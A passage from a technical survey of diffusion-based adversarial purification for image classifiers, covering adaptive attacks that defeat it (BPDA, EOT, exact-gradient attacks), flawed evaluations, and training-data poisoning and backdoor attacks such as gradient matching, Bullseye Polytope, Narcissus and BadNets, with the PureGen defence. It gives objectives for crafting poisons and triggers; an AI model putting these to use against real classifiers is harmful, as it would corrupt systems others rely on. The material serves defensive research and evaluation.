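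Even so, the perturbation may not survive the reverse process, in which the diffusion model moves the noisy picture towards likely natural images without access to the original image or the attacker's direction. A perturbation designed for the classifier alone usually does no harm afterwards. When Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the undefended classifier and then cleaned the resulting images, accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as on clean images. The cleaned image may still differ from the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers more often smooth a perturbation into a harmless pattern than restore the classifier's original response.

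The calculation rules out the simple argument that the noise overwhelms any change of this size. Whether a change survives depends on the reverse process, and an attacker who can compute gradients through the purifier can search for a change that survives.

### Using the input as a guide

Several later methods are designed to keep more of the picture's content. At every reverse step, GDMP, introduced in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), measures the distance D between the picture being cleaned and a version of the input with the same amount of noise. It then shifts the next picture by −s · Σ · ∇D, where Σ is the variance of the step and s sets the strength of the shift. GDMP also repeats the whole cleaning process. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), the original tests used four rounds of 36 noising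 and 36 denoising steps against PGD, and two rounds of 50 noising and 50 denoising steps against BPDA.

On CIFAR-10, GDMP reached 90.10% robust accuracy with guidance and 88.74% without it, against an attacker with access only to the classifier. The guidance has an obvious weakness because it pulls the purified image towards the input, which may be the attacked image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found GDMP most robust with the guidance switched off. Li and colleagues later attacked the classifier and purifier together and measured 22.07% robust accuracy for GDMP, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure.

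*MimicDiffusion* (2023) goes further and generates the cleaned picture from pure noise, so the input affects it only through guidance. It aims to follow the path the diffusion model would have taken if guided by the clean image. Its two guidance terms use the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between colour values. The gradient of this distance depends only on whether each value is too high or too low, so a small perturbation leaves it unchanged wherever the two pictures differ by more than the perturbation. The paper reports better results than earlier defences under AutoAttack, PGD and BPDA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the guidance still comes from the attacked image, so the attacker keeps some influence over the result.

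A classifier can also guide the reverse process. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) uses a robust classifier, which should be harder to fool than an ordinary one. If an attack does fool it, the guidance pushes the image further towards the wrong class.

### Training the purifier on attacked images

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has only learned to remove random noise. ADBM, the method of Li and colleagues, also trains it to remove perturbations. During training, the model receives a clean image with both random noise and an attacker's change δ added. The share of δ is full at the starting noise level and falls to zero by the end of the reverse process. The training loss has the form

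E ‖ c(t) · δ + noise − ε_θ(x(t), t) ‖²,

where ε_θ is the model's estimate of what to remove and c(t) gives the attacker's change the right weight at each time. With c(t) = 0 and no change in the input, this is the ordinary diffusion loss.

Li and colleagues make the perturbation δ by running three steps of PGD through the purifier and a frozen classifier. They draw the noise and the diffusion time once per training step and keep both fixed during the attack, so they don't have to average over many random runs. They start from an existing diffusion model and train it for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of its original training.

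The evaluation of ADBM used PGD with 200 steps, full gradients through the purifier, and 20 noise samples per step. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-70-16, ADBM kept 47.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.9% against 92.5%. ADBM was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but it also improved accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 1, from 60.8% to 63.3%.

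Classifiers adversarially trained with generated data did much better against the type of attack used in training. In the same comparison, Wang et al.'s classifier kept 70.72% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but 28.98% under the ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, ADBM kept 25.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, while the best adversarially trained classifier kept 50.3%. Purification therefore looks more useful against unfamiliar attacks than as a replacement for adversarial training under a known budget.

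*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) has a similar aim. It applies a random transformation that damages the perturbation, then uses a generative model to repair the image. The developer fine-tunes this model with the true labels so that the classifier labels the repaired image correctly. According to Li and colleagues, AToP's developers found it ineffective for diffusion models, so it is not a simple way to improve DiffPure.

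### Changing the noise

DiffPure adds equally strong noise to every part of every image. *MANI-Pure* (2025) replaces the noise term √(1 − α) · noise with √(1 − α) · W ⊙ noise, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the weights W depend on how strong each frequency is in the image. High frequencies correspond to fine detail and low frequencies to broad shapes, so the defender can add more noise where an attack is likely to be and less where the content is. FreqPure, an earlier method, does not change the added noise but recombines frequencies during the reverse process.

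*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) instead adds far more noise. Its diffusion model does not shrink the picture, and the noise's standard deviation is raised to 16, compared with about 0.34 in the same units for DiffPure at t* = 0.1. At that level, the length of a full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is only about 0.2 times the noise's standard deviation along the perturbation's direction, but the picture has practically disappeared too.

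To recover the picture, each reverse step combines the diffusion model's update with a pull towards a target a small random distance from the input. This keeps the result close to the input without copying it exactly. The pull stops before the end, and the diffusion model completes the last steps alone. When the pull continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the pull restored the perturbation. The strong noise therefore does not remove the attack permanently, and the result depends on how much of the perturbation the final steps can remove.

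Nguyen and colleagues report that a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 keeps 59.52% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with 20 noise samples, and 71.09% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, they report 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% under AutoAttack, and describe the latter as a record for both purification and adversarial training. But the adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison date from 2019 to 2021, and the top model on RobustBench reaches 62.12% with a different network. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed to target their correction step to future work.

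### The attack behind each figure

The next table lists reported results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. "Full PGD" is the 200-step attack through both purifier and classifier.

| Defence | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Strongest of five, classifier only | 85% | 46% | Song and colleagues |
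| GDMP | PGD, classifier only | 93.5% | 90.10% | *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 89.02% | 81.40% | Nie and colleagues |
| NADD | BPDA | 89.76% | 85.24% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack | 89.02% | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| NADD | AutoAttack | 90.22% | 71.09% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| NADD | Full PGD | 90.22% | 59.52% | Nguyen and colleagues |
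| ADBM | Full PGD | 91.9% | 47.7% | Li and colleagues |
| DiffPure | Full PGD | 92.5% | 42.2% | Li and colleagues |
| GDMP | Full PGD | 93.16% | 22.07% | Li and colleagues |

The choice of attack affects the results more than most differences between defences do. DiffPure falls from 81.40% to 42.2% down the table, and GDMP goes from the highest figure to the lowest. NADD's lead over ADBM under full PGD is promising, but different teams measured the two figures, and neither tested the other's method.

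### Time and clean accuracy

Cleaning slows every classification. On a V100 graphics processor, Nie and colleagues measured 0.055 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image without cleaning and 10.56 seconds with DiffPure at t* = 0.1. At that rate, processing the 10,000 test images one at a time would take more than 29 hours. An ImageNet image took 0.062 seconds without cleaning and 17.14 seconds with DiffPure at t* = 0.15. Older methods are also slow. PixelDefend cleaned 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second, and Defense-GAN runs its generator 2,000 times for each image.

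Newer samplers remove much of this time. Li and colleagues switched to DDIM, a deterministic sampler that can skip steps, and reduced the time on a smaller graphics processor from 4.42 seconds with 100 reverse steps to 0.060 seconds with one. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 43.0% with one step and 42.2% with five. The original sampler cannot skip steps this way, and its clean accuracy fell to 17.58% with one step. On ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.08 seconds per picture for NADD, 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for a version that cleans each picture eight times. The purifier also takes up memory. Li and colleagues used one with 104 million weights, in addition to the classifier's 267 million.

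The loss of clean accuracy has been harder to avoid. Without cleaning, a WRN-70-16 classifier labelled 97.02% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.5% after DiffPure and 91.9% after ADBM. Purification saves the defender from retraining the classifier, but both results are below the 93.25% of Wang et al.'s adversarially trained classifier of the same design. On TinyImageNet, ADBM lowered clean accuracy from 69.49% to 59.6%, slightly above the 57.59% of Wang et al.'s classifier.

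## How attackers who know the defence defeat test-time cleaning

DiffPure was about twice as accurate under BPDA as under PGD with gradients through the whole purifier. The defence was the same in both tests, so BPDA must have missed adversarial examples that PGD found. Researchers who re-examined purification corrected earlier evaluations by computing the gradients more accurately and checking each attacked image against many random cleanings instead of one.

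### Gradient masking

PGD uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value. A defence masks its gradients when this information is missing or misleading. This stops searches that rely on gradients, but images that would fool the classifier still exist nearby.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three reasons an attacker may not get a useful gradient. A step such as rounding colour values to a few levels has no useful gradient because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output. A random step gives a different gradient on every run, so a direction that works on one run may fail on the next. A defence that runs a network many times in a row can make the gradient almost zero or enormous. Diffusion purifiers use random steps and run a network many times, so they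 can cause both of the last two problems.

Some test results are a warning that gradients may be masked:

- Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box attacks, as with Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST.
- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget hardly helps the attacker.
- Accuracy stays above zero with no budget at all, when the attacker could simply replace the picture.

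Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers had claimed, but not proved, white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the attack limits in the original papers.

### Two ways around a masked gradient

BPDA runs the real purifier g but, when computing gradients, replaces it with a stand-in that returns its input unchanged. With f as the classifier, the attacker uses

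∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

A purifier is supposed to return nearly the same picture, so the approximation is often good enough. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them. Using the approximation for the forward pass as well would mean attacking a different system from the one deployed, and doing so did not work at all against PixelDefend.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker looks for an image that fails on average over the defence's random choices, and follows the average gradient:

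∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y),

where t is the random defence and t₁ to t_N are separate runs of it. The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of N, so 100 runs have a tenth of the error of a single run.

One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures. In its designers' tests, the classifier was still 32.8% accurate under the strongest attack, and they thought it computationally impossible to attack over more of the random resizings and paddings. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten trials.

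### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

The PixelDefend paper had dismissed attacks that backpropagate through PixelCNN because the gradients vanish and the attacks need a lot of computation. BPDA avoids both problems, and it reduced the defence's accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier trained with PGD did not make it more robust.

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first asked whether the generator G could draw adversarial digits itself. They searched for a latent code z that minimises

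‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier makes a mistake. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it does not vanish. The search succeeded for every MNIST digit they tried, and the changes were on average only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect Defense-GAN would find that such an image is already one of the generator's own outputs, return it unchanged and let the classifier mislabel it.

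In practice, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and its gradient steps end at an image slightly different from the attacker's, which often undoes the attack. The team therefore used BPDA, which lowered accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness depended on the search being inaccurate, so a better search might have weakened the defence.

### Why long denoising chains gave wrong gradients

DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and each step runs a network with tens of layers, so an attacker has to differentiate through thousands of layers. The chain rule multiplies the effects of the steps together. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrank by 10% at each step would end at about 0.003% of its original size, and one that grew by 10% would end at almost 14,000 times its original size. Ordinary software also stores the intermediate values of every layer, which takes more memory than a graphics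 processor has.

Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by numerically solving a second differential equation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim suspected that the numerical solver made this gradient inaccurate. They instead built their attack on a shortened version of the defence, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that they could differentiate through it directly. They then tested the resulting images against the defence with all its steps.

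With 200 steps of PGD and 20 noise samples per step, the short chain reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. GDMP's accuracy fell to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA. Guidance made GDMP less robust, but this was not visible under BPDA, where accuracy was between 74% and 76% with or without guidance. With better gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance by squared distance, and 6.88% with guidance by a measure of structural similarity.

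Lee and Kim found the same problem in a defence without a diffusion model. SODEF adds a differential equation to a classifier that on its own keeps 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but accuracy was 49.28% when it used exact gradients, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, dealt with memory by storing only the image after each step. Their software then recomputes one step at a time while working backwards, so memory use hardly grows with the length of the chain. To counter vanishing gradients, they added a second term to the attacker's objective:

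L = L_class + λ · E[ w(t) · d(x(t), x′(t)) ].

Here L_class is the usual classification loss, x(t) is the image while the purifier is adding noise, and x′(t) is the image at the same noise level while the purifier is removing it. The new term pushes x(t) and x′(t) apart, which spoils the reconstruction. It applies at many points along the chain, so part of the gradient is backpropagated through only a short stretch of it.

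The attack also continues after the classifier's first mistake, because a random defence may lead to a wrong label by chance on one run and the right label for the same image on the next.

Under the new attack, DiffPure's accuracy with a WRN-28-10 fell to 46.88%, from the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues had measured. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%. A related purifier based on DDPM kept 75.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA but 54.69% under the new attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left DiffPure with 82.81% accuracy.

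Kang and colleagues found that longer chains were harder to attack but lost too much clean accuracy. Lee and Kim found that as the purifier added noise for more steps, robust accuracy rose until 200 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps and then fell.

### Why one random cleaning is a poor test

All these tests cleaned each finished adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier got it right. But a randomised defence fails on a given image with some probability, and a single trial gives only a poor estimate of that probability.

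How robust an attacked image appears depends on how many times the test cleans it and how many mislabellings count as a failure. Suppose the classifier mislabels the image after 20% of cleanings. A test with one cleaning will count it as robust 80% of the time. With ten cleanings, the image will count as robust about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) if a single mislabelling is a failure, but about 99.4% of the time if failure requires more than five.

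The right rule for counting an image as robust depends on how people use the classifier. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) give the example of a login system that blocks a user after ten attempts, where an attacker needs the defence to fail only once in those ten. A spammer facing a filter that keeps no record of past attempts can resubmit the same image indefinitely. In such cases the relevant measure is worst-case robustness, which counts an image as robust only if every cleaning leads to the right label. A defender can also clean each image several times and take a majority vote, so that occasional failures do not change the final label.

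DiffHammer, an attack published in 2024, introduced worst-case testing for diffusion purifiers. It assumes that only some of the purifier's random paths are vulnerable, and it tries to ignore misleading gradients from the rest. According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer reported worst-case robust accuracy of 22.66% for DiffPure and 27.54% for GDMP, using ten cleanings.

### Errors in the attack software

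Kassis and colleagues then checked the code behind these results and found mistakes in all the earlier implementations of exact gradients. One was a rounding error that could make the software recompute a denoising step with a slightly different time value from the original run. These differences accumulated, and over DiffPure's usual 100 steps the error became as large as the gradient itself.

The problem was bigger for the guided purifiers GDMP and MimicDiffusion, in which the input image influences every denoising step through the guidance. The attack software left this influence out of its gradient calculation. The guidance is a gradient, so including it requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. For GDMP, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient. In MimicDiffusion, the input affects the result only through the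 guidance, so the attacker had no meaningful gradient.

Earlier attacks also averaged gradients over only 10 to 20 noise samples, although the gradients kept getting steadier up to about 64. DiffHammer's code also wrongly combined images from the full chain with gradients meant for a shorter one.

The next table follows DiffPure through the re-evaluations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Tested by | Classifier | An image fails if | Robust accuracy |
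|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | one cleaning fails | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | one cleaning fails | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | one cleaning fails | 46.88% |
| DiffHammer | WRN-70-16 | any of 10 fails | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | one cleaning fails | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | any of 20 fails | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | any of 10 fails | 17.19% |
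| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | the majority of 10 is wrong | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | the majority of 128 is wrong | 47.72% |

Three teams that computed gradients in different ways measured 47% to 48% accuracy under attack after one cleaning. Li and colleagues, who also differentiated through the full chain, measured between 41% and 46% on a WRN-70-16. The original 70.64% is clearly too high. Kassis and colleagues got their 48.05% with only ten attack steps, using AutoAttack without the additional loss from DiffAttack. That loss seems unnecessary once the gradients are right. On ImageNet it even weakened the attack: majority-vote accuracy was 42.21% with the loss and 32.81% without it.

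The drop below 40% comes largely from the stricter rules. In the test that gave 17.19%, the program checked ten new cleanings after each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first mistake. The attack therefore had up to 1,000 chances, although the image changed along the way. The test with 20 cleanings checked only the finished image.

The attack may not have caused all of those failures, because random cleaning sometimes makes the classifier mislabel an unattacked image too. If this happened 2% of the time, ten cleanings would produce at least one error 18% of the time. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy with a single cleaning, so their worst-case figures have no matching baseline. Raising the number of cleanings from 10 to 128 left DiffPure's worst-case accuracy almost unchanged, at 17.58%, which suggests that about one attacked image in six is hardly ever misclassified.

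GDMP did worse than DiffPure, with a robust accuracy of 7.03% in the worst case and 16.8% by a majority vote of ten. MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell the most. Its paper reported 92.67% with a WRN-28-10, but when Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients, they measured 2.73% in the worst case over 128 cleanings and 25.78% by majority vote.

### What the attack does to the purifier

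DiffPure's defenders argued that its output is always a natural image, so an attacker can only try to slip past it. A theorem by Kassis and colleagues describes the attack differently. Let q(u | x) be the probability density with which cleaning x produces the image u. The chance that the classifier gets x wrong is then

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | u) · q(u | x) du.

The attacker cannot change the first factor, which depends only on the classifier and the cleaned image. The attacker can only choose an x for which the purifier more often produces images that the classifier gets wrong. According to the theorem, the ordinary attack, with exact gradients averaged over the noise, already does this. It needs no separate method to steer the purifier, whose network is as open to manipulation as any other.

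The attack changes only the input and leaves the purifier's weights the same, although the paper describes it as modifying them. The theorem shows what the attack optimises, but not how far Q can rise within a given budget or whether PGD will find the best image. The evidence of success comes from the experiments, though the attack failed on about two images in five in the majority-vote test.

### Smooth changes that survive cleaning

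An ordinary pixel attack often shifts neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. The noise added during cleaning hides such fine patterns, and the denoising network tends to smooth them away. Kassis and colleagues therefore tried changes that vary slowly across the picture. Their low-frequency attack blends each pixel with its neighbours, using a different learned blend at every position. It adapts an earlier method for removing watermarks from images.

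The attack is limited to an LPIPS distance of 0.05 rather than by a pixel budget. LPIPS compares two images by a network's internal features and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. On CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over 128 cleanings, DiffPure kept 2.73% accuracy with a WRN-28-10 classifier and 3.13% with a WRN-70-16, while GDMP kept at most 0.39%. On ImageNet, with a majority vote over eight cleanings, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.39%.

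An adversarially trained WRN-28-10 did no better, at 0.78%. The paper's wording suggests that DiffPure cleaned the images before they reached this classifier, so the figure may not apply to adversarial training alone.

These figures come from 256 test images per dataset, so the 3.13% is eight images and the 0.78% is two. Sampling error cannot explain a fall from 70% to 3%, but it matters for closer comparisons. The paper gives no error bars, but the 39.45% by majority vote has a margin of error of about six points either way.

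The similarity limit is a more serious qualification. A change with an LPIPS distance of 0.05 may shift some colour values by far more than 8/255, so the low-frequency results are not directly comparable with the others. The team took the threshold from earlier work and published sample pictures, but did not test whether people could see the changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that a simpler pixel attack is more effective at the same LPIPS limit. The special filters therefore seem less important, but the defence is still vulnerable.

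### Majority voting compared with adversarial training

Purification works best with voting. Voting over 128 cleanings raised DiffPure's clean accuracy on a WRN-70-16 from 89.06% to 92.19%, and its robust accuracy was 47.72%. Wang et al.'s adversarially trained classifier of the same design has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy at the same budget. Even without generated images, adversarial training reached 57.14% robust accuracy, still higher than DiffPure's.

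The vote is also slow. On an A100 graphics processor, cleaning a CIFAR-10 image 128 times took about 26.5 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for cleaning it once. Kassis and colleagues suggest ten cleanings as a practical default, which took 6.5 seconds.

The gap on ImageNet is similar. With perturbations of up to 4/255, majority votes of eight gave accuracies between 29.69% and 32.83%, while Gowal and colleagues had reached 42.57% by adversarially training a ResNet-50 without generated images. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

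Nie and colleagues reported that putting a purifier in front of a robust classifier made it more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they used better gradients in the attack. A classifier trained by Gowal and colleagues kept 69.03% accuracy under PGD on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier with DiffPure's usual amount of noise, and 52.97% with twice as many noising steps. The classifier had not been trained on purified images, and the purifier's distortions added to the effect of the attack.

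### Why RobustBench excludes randomised defences

RobustBench ranks classifiers using AutoAttack, whose standard version is meant for deterministic classifiers. Lee and Kim's measurements show how misleading the ranking would be if it included randomised purifiers. With a WRN-70-16, DiffPure had 66.06% accuracy under AutoAttack and an adversarially trained classifier had 66.10%, so they would rank about equally. Under PGD with averaged gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 51.13% and the adversarially trained classifier's was 69.03%.

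AutoAttack was the stronger test for the deterministic classifier, as its designers intended, but it was much weaker against DiffPure. RobustBench could adopt EOT for random defences, but the results would still depend on how many noise samples the attacker averages, how many times the tester cleans each image, and what counts as failure. The definition of failure alone can change the result by more than 20 points, as the DiffPure table shows.

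### Is randomness a real defence?

Some researchers think randomness makes purification robust, rather than being a flaw in the tests. According to Kassis and colleagues, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues argues that the noise hides the classifier's weak points from the attacker. Liu and colleagues agreed that testing an image with only one cleaning is too lenient, so they tested each finished image 20 times. They still measured robustness of 56.25% for DiffPure and 40.97% for GDMP. Kassis and colleagues applied the same rule with corrected gradients and obtained 30.86% and 10.55%.

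Randomness seems to offer some protection, since many attacked images are misclassified on some runs but classified correctly by a vote across runs. The benefit is smaller than early tests suggested. Li and colleagues found a gap of less than five points between random and deterministic versions of DiffPure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that randomness has raised concerns about gradient masking.

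Image compression is a useful comparison because it can clean images without any randomness. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. Some are trained only to stay close to the original, while others are also trained to fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves where the exact texture is gone. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective of several attacks designed for these defences.

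| Compression method | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 0.98% | 11.83% | 0.02% | 6.65% |
| MRIC | 26.68% | 39.00% | 12.20% | 21.10% |
| CRDR | 16.30% | 34.50% | 8.60% | 21.18% |
| JPEG | 5.19% | – | 0.24% | – |

Realistic reconstructions were harder to attack in every case. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain this, because the methods are deterministic, the attackers had access to their gradients, and the team also tried BPDA with a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. They think the detail the compressor invents covers the perturbation and keeps the classifier's input looking natural.

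That may be right, but the attacks generally used ten PGD steps, far fewer than the 200 in the best tests of diffusion purifiers. The team ran only PGD on MRIC, which has the highest score at 4/255. More steps could lower the figures, and 39.00% is already below what ordinary adversarial training achieves with the same type of network. Räber and colleagues criticise Lee and Kim for a similar omission. Lee and Kim's improved purifier, which uses eight rounds of cleaning, kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT, but they did not design a new attack tailored to it.

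### Defences that still block gradients

Papers on new purifiers still report high accuracy under attacks that lack access to part of the defence. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) blur the image with a small averaging filter, then restore the detail with a diffusion model built for enlarging pictures. They report 81% to 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack and PGD with EOT. If these figures held up, the method would beat every entry on RobustBench.

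In their white-box test, however, the team computed gradients only through the diffusion model. They left out the blurring step because their implementation cuts off the gradient there. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, a simple linear operation with an exact gradient, so an attacker could write an implementation that includes it. The team also ran BPDA, which left 81.24% accuracy, but BPDA had left DiffPure above 80% too. The same paper lists MimicDiffusion at 68.20% under PGD with EOT, far above the 25.78% it kept by majority vote once the attack included its guidance. The new defence may be better than DiffPure, but these tests cannot show that.

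### Keeping the purifier secret

Kassis and colleagues suggest that defenders could improve purification by changing the cleaning process in ways the attacker does not know. Gradients computed on a public purifier would then be less useful.

Results from July 2026 make test-time cleaning less promising. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes attacks built against one public diffusion purifier and then used unchanged on eight other cleaning methods, including blurring, JPEG compression, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. The attacker never queried these eight systems or saw their gradients. At a budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had labelled correctly beforehand. The attacks used plain projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation and a shortened denoising chain.

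The paper's explanation is that purifiers are all meant to keep the same features of an image, so a change that survives one is likely to survive the others. Attacks made on weak purifiers such as simple filters did not transfer well to diffusion models, which fits this explanation. All the systems in the experiment used the same classifier, which the attacker could access. A defender who also kept the classifier secret would be harder to attack, though the experiment does not measure by how much. Randomly switching between purifiers is unlikely to help much if one image can fool most of them.

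## Cleaning training data of targeted poisons and backdoors

An attacker who poisons training data has fewer chances than one who attacks at test time. The attacker must finish the poisons before the defender cleans them, and cannot keep resubmitting an image until a random cleaning fails. The defender also cleans each image only once, so the purifier's speed matters less. However, the classifier may learn from any traces of the poison that remain.

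### Four attacks that researchers use as tests

Shafahi and colleagues' poisons imitate the target's internal description, which works best when the developer retrains only the last layer. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, match gradients instead, so that the attack also works on networks trained from scratch. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label a particular photograph t of an otter as "dog". Adding the otter to the training set with that label would be enough, because it would push the weights towards the mistake. The attacker can't do this, but can alter some real dog pictures so that together they push the weights in nearly the same direction. Using an ordinary trained network, the attacker looks for small changes δᵢ that minimise

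1 − cos( ∇_θ L(F_θ(t), dog), Σᵢ ∇_θ L(F_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), dog) ),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. The developer's network will have different weights, but the effect mostly carries over. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% when the team used the objective of Shafahi and colleagues in the same procedure. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images (about 640) by up to 8/255 gave a success rate of 80%.

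Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, attack developers who fine-tune an existing network on a small dataset. The attacker makes k poisons p₁ to p_k that surround the target in the network's feature space, with the target at their centre:

min over p₁, …, p_k of Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

Here φᵢ(x) is the internal description of image x in the i-th of several substitute networks. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so if it labels every poison "ship", it must also give that label to their average, which is close to the target. An earlier attack only required the target to be somewhere among the poisons. The target often ended up near the edge, where a slightly different network might still classify it correctly.

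Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack from 2022. As Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, in *PureGen*, describe it, the attacker needs training images from the target class only, plus some unrelated public pictures. The attacker trains a substitute classifier on both and then searches for one faint pattern ρ, as large as the whole image, that makes the target class more recognisable to the classifier:

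min over ρ of Σ L(F(x + ρ), target class), summed over images x of that class.

The attacker adds ρ to some of these images, which keep their correct labels. The developer's classifier learns to associate ρ with the class, so the attacker can then add ρ to any other picture to get that label.

In the cruder patch-trigger attack from BadNets, the attacker stamps a small pattern, such as a white square, on pictures from other classes and changes their labels to the target class.

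| Attack | Share of training images altered in tests | Size of change | Training labels | Test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 1% of CIFAR-10, 0.05% to 0.1% of ImageNet | 8/255 or 16/255 | Correct | Unchanged |
| Bullseye Polytope | 1% or 10% of 500 fine-tuning images | About 26/255 | Correct | Unchanged |
| Narcissus | 1% or 10% of CIFAR-10 | 8/255 or 16/255 | Correct | Carries the pattern |
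| BadNets patch | 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of a 100-class ImageNet subset | Small visible square | Wrong | Carries the square |

All four attacks start from existing photographs, but attackers can also synthesise the starting images, as in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*.

### How PureGen cleans a dataset

PureGen, the defence of Bhat and colleagues, has four steps:

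1. Train an energy-based model or a diffusion model on images that do not overlap with the classifier's training set. For CIFAR-10, the team used 70,000 ImageNet pictures from CINIC-10, a collection in the same format.
2. Start the model's sampling process from each training image. The defender does not know which images are poisoned, so all of them get the same treatment.
3. Stop after a limited number of steps, usually 150 for the energy-based model and 75 for the diffusion model.
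4. Store the results with their original labels and train the classifier as usual. Test images need no cleaning.

Each step of the energy-based version is one Langevin update, a small noisy step towards lower energy that depends only on the current image. After enough updates, the result would retain nothing of the starting picture, but the perturbation fades much sooner than the content. A picture of a horse lies in a wide valley of low energy along with similar pictures, and small random steps rarely carry it over the ridge into another valley. A perturbation of 8/255 is too small to move the picture into a different valley and only raises it up the side of its own. Bhat and colleagues found that poisoned images had considerably higher energy than clean ones. The updates therefore start to remove the perturbation at once, while the picture remains a horse.

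The team also found that after about 150 Langevin steps or 75 diffusion steps, a cleaned poison was closer to the unpoisoned original than to the poisoned version. Unpoisoned images ended up about as far from their originals as cleaned poisons did, so cleaning removes some detail from every image.

Like DiffPure, the diffusion version adds noise to an image and then removes it. Bhat and colleagues trained the model on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels. The resulting model can't generate realistic pictures from pure noise, but it uses all its capacity to repair images. Against Narcissus at 16/255, with 125 cleaning steps, clean accuracy was 89.75%, compared with 87.98% with a model trained on all the levels. Attack success was also lower, at 4.36% compared with 6.43%, but this difference was smaller than the variation between classes.

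### Results, and how close JPEG comes

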